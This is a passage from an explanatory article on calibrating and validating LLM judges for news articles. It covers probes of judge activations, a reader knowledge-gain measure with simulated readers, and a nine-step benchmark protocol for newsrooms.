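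Corrections of this kind can be accurate when people have annotated enough data. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* reports a regression that reduced the largest error on feedback about code to 1.2%, half that of the best method for combining judges' votes. The regression required about 200 hours of human annotation.

### Reading the judge's internal states

A judge's score may leave out information that the model has computed. As a model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which it uses to produce its answer. Haldar and colleagues recorded the activations of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 just before each model scored a news summary. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into separate features, to find the few dozen features that differed most between summaries that experts had rated well and those they had rated badly. They trained a probe,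 a simple statistical model, to predict the experts' ratings from those features.

The table shows how closely the judges' own scores and the probes' predictions agree with the experts' median rating, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. The last column gives the earlier figures for a single expert, which come from the full set of summaries instead of the 320 in the test.

| Criterion | Gemma 3: score / probe | Qwen 3.5: score / probe | One expert |
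|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 / 0.68 | 0.59 / 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Consistency | 0.64 / 0.56 | 0.53 / 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Fluency | −0.42 / 0.56 | −0.11 / 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Relevance | 0.48 / 0.54 | 0.52 / 0.59 | 0.42 |

The probes agreed with the experts better than the judges' scores did in seven of the eight cases, although the gains for relevance are small enough to be due to chance. Except on consistency, the probes came about as close to the experts' shared view as a single expert did, or closer.

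The probes had an advantage because they were trained on 1,280 expert ratings and the judges were given none. To allow for this, Haldar and colleagues trained another model on the same ratings, with only the judge's probabilities for each score as input. On fluency, this raised alpha to 0.38 for Gemma 3 and 0.39 for Qwen 3.5, still well below the probes. Part of the judges' error therefore seems to come from converting an assessment into a number.

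Again in seven of eight cases, more features marked bad summaries than good ones. On consistency, for example, Gemma 3 had 66 features for bad summaries and 21 for good ones. This fits the idea that judges look mainly for faults, but features for bad summaries were also easier to detect because most of the summaries were good.

A newsroom can't use probes with a model it can use only through a company's interface, because probes need access to the model's activations. Training them would also take far more rated articles than fitting a simple line. Summaries of the same article appeared in both the training and the test data, so the probes might do worse on new articles. Haldar and colleagues recommend probes for diagnosing a judge, not for replacing its scores.

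### Measuring what readers learn

Another option is to test what an article does for its readers. Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEGAIN*, gave people questions about a scientific finding before and after they read about it. The knowledge gain is the rise in the share of correct answers. Because a reader who starts with a high score has little room to improve, the researchers also calculate a normalised gain:

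(score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A reader who goes from 40% to 85% gains 45 of the 60 points they had left to learn, which is a normalised gain of 0.75.

In the first experiment, thirty science and engineering undergraduates read texts on thirty topics. The texts were professionally written news articles, abstracts of the research papers or social media posts. Each topic had six questions, with "I do not know" as an option. Scores rose by 59 points with news articles, 54 with abstracts and 27 with posts. The difference between news articles and abstracts was not statistically significant, and news articles took almost twice as long to read as abstracts (168 seconds compared with 92). However, the questions came from the abstracts, so the scores didn't measure what readers learned from material a news article added, such as an outside scientist's criticism or an explanation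 of why the finding mattered.

The researchers then used a model to simulate readers. When they only told it to answer as a student would, it got 92% of the questions right, compared with 35% for people. They lowered its score to 39% by making it answer from a short summary of what a reader might remember and letting it express uncertainty. Soós and colleagues used the simulated readers to select articles for training a small news-writing model.

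People learned slightly more from this model's articles than from those of a rival system, with a normalised gain of 0.78 compared with 0.72. The difference in the simple gain, 46 points compared with 45, was not significant. People also preferred the model's articles in 87% of direct comparisons. For individual topics, though, simulated readers' gains predicted people's gains poorly, so simulated readers can help filter drafts but can't replace a test with people.

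In this study, an ordinary LLM judge's scores for twenty articles had a correlation of only 0.19 with human ratings, and none of the four dimensions it scored clearly predicted what readers learned. Twenty articles are too few for precise figures, and none of the raters was described as a journalist. Measuring what readers learn can't show whether an article is fair or fit to publish. But it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the article, so a newsroom can use it to identify a judge that gives high scores to impressive but uninformative text.

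### A protocol for a news benchmark

Suppose a newsroom wants to compare three article-writing systems and have a judge do most of the rating. The following procedure avoids the main weaknesses of existing studies. The sample sizes are illustrative.

1. **Collect articles on the same events.** Choose 60 recent events and have each system write about all of them from the same sources. Add the article that a professional wrote about each event, which makes 240 articles. The professional articles show whether the judge can recognise publishable work.

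2. **Get blind ratings from several professionals.** Have three journalists or editors score every article on each dimension and say whether they would publish it. They should work separately, and they should not know who wrote an article or how the judge scored it. Give all the articles the same layout, and treat source references the same way throughout, so that the format doesn't identify the system. Each rater should read an equal number of articles from every source, or a strict rater could lower one system's average. At fifteen minutes per rating, this takes 180 hours.

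3. **Check whether three raters are enough.** If they agree as well as the European editors did on in-depth analysis, the average of three will have a reliability of about 0.73 to 0.83. If they agree only as well as those editors did on how forward-looking an article was, it will be 0.33 to 0.47. In that case, the newsroom should add raters or rewrite the criterion before blaming the judge.

4. **Score the same 240 articles with the judge.** Record the model version, prompt, rubric and scale. Score each dimension in a separate call, and supply the source documents for accuracy.

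5. **Set some events aside.** Use 40 events to choose examples for the prompt and fit any correction, and keep the other 20 for the final test. All four articles on an event should stay in the same group, so that the test measures performance on new stories.

6. **Report the offset for each dimension and system.** If the difference between the judge's score and the professionals' average typically varies by 0.8 points from article to article, 60 articles will give each offset a margin of about 0.2. If the offsets differ between systems by more than their margins allow, subtracting a constant won't work.

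7. **Report rank agreement for each dimension.** Count how often the judge and the professionals prefer the same article on an event, and keep comparisons between strong systems separate from easy ones. Then compare the judge with a single professional, using the average of the other two as the standard for both. Otherwise the judge has the easier target. In one of Mukherjee and colleagues' tests, the judges' correlation with individual raters was 0.42, below the 0.47 between the raters themselves. Measured against the average of all three raters, it rose to 0.52, which made the judges look better than people.

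8. **Correct only what the test supports.** Use a line for scores and Lee and colleagues' formula for pass rates, with intervals that include the uncertainty from the calibration set. Keep a correction only if it improves agreement on the 20 events set aside. Where the judge ranks articles poorly, leave that dimension to people.

9. **Repeat the check whenever the judge changes.** A new version's scores are not comparable with the old ones until it has scored the same 240 articles. This takes none of the journalists' time, because their ratings already exist. The newsroom can then fit a new correction, as *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* recommends. When a new writing system arrives, journalists do need to rate a sample of its articles, since it may make mistakes that the old calibration set doesn't contain.
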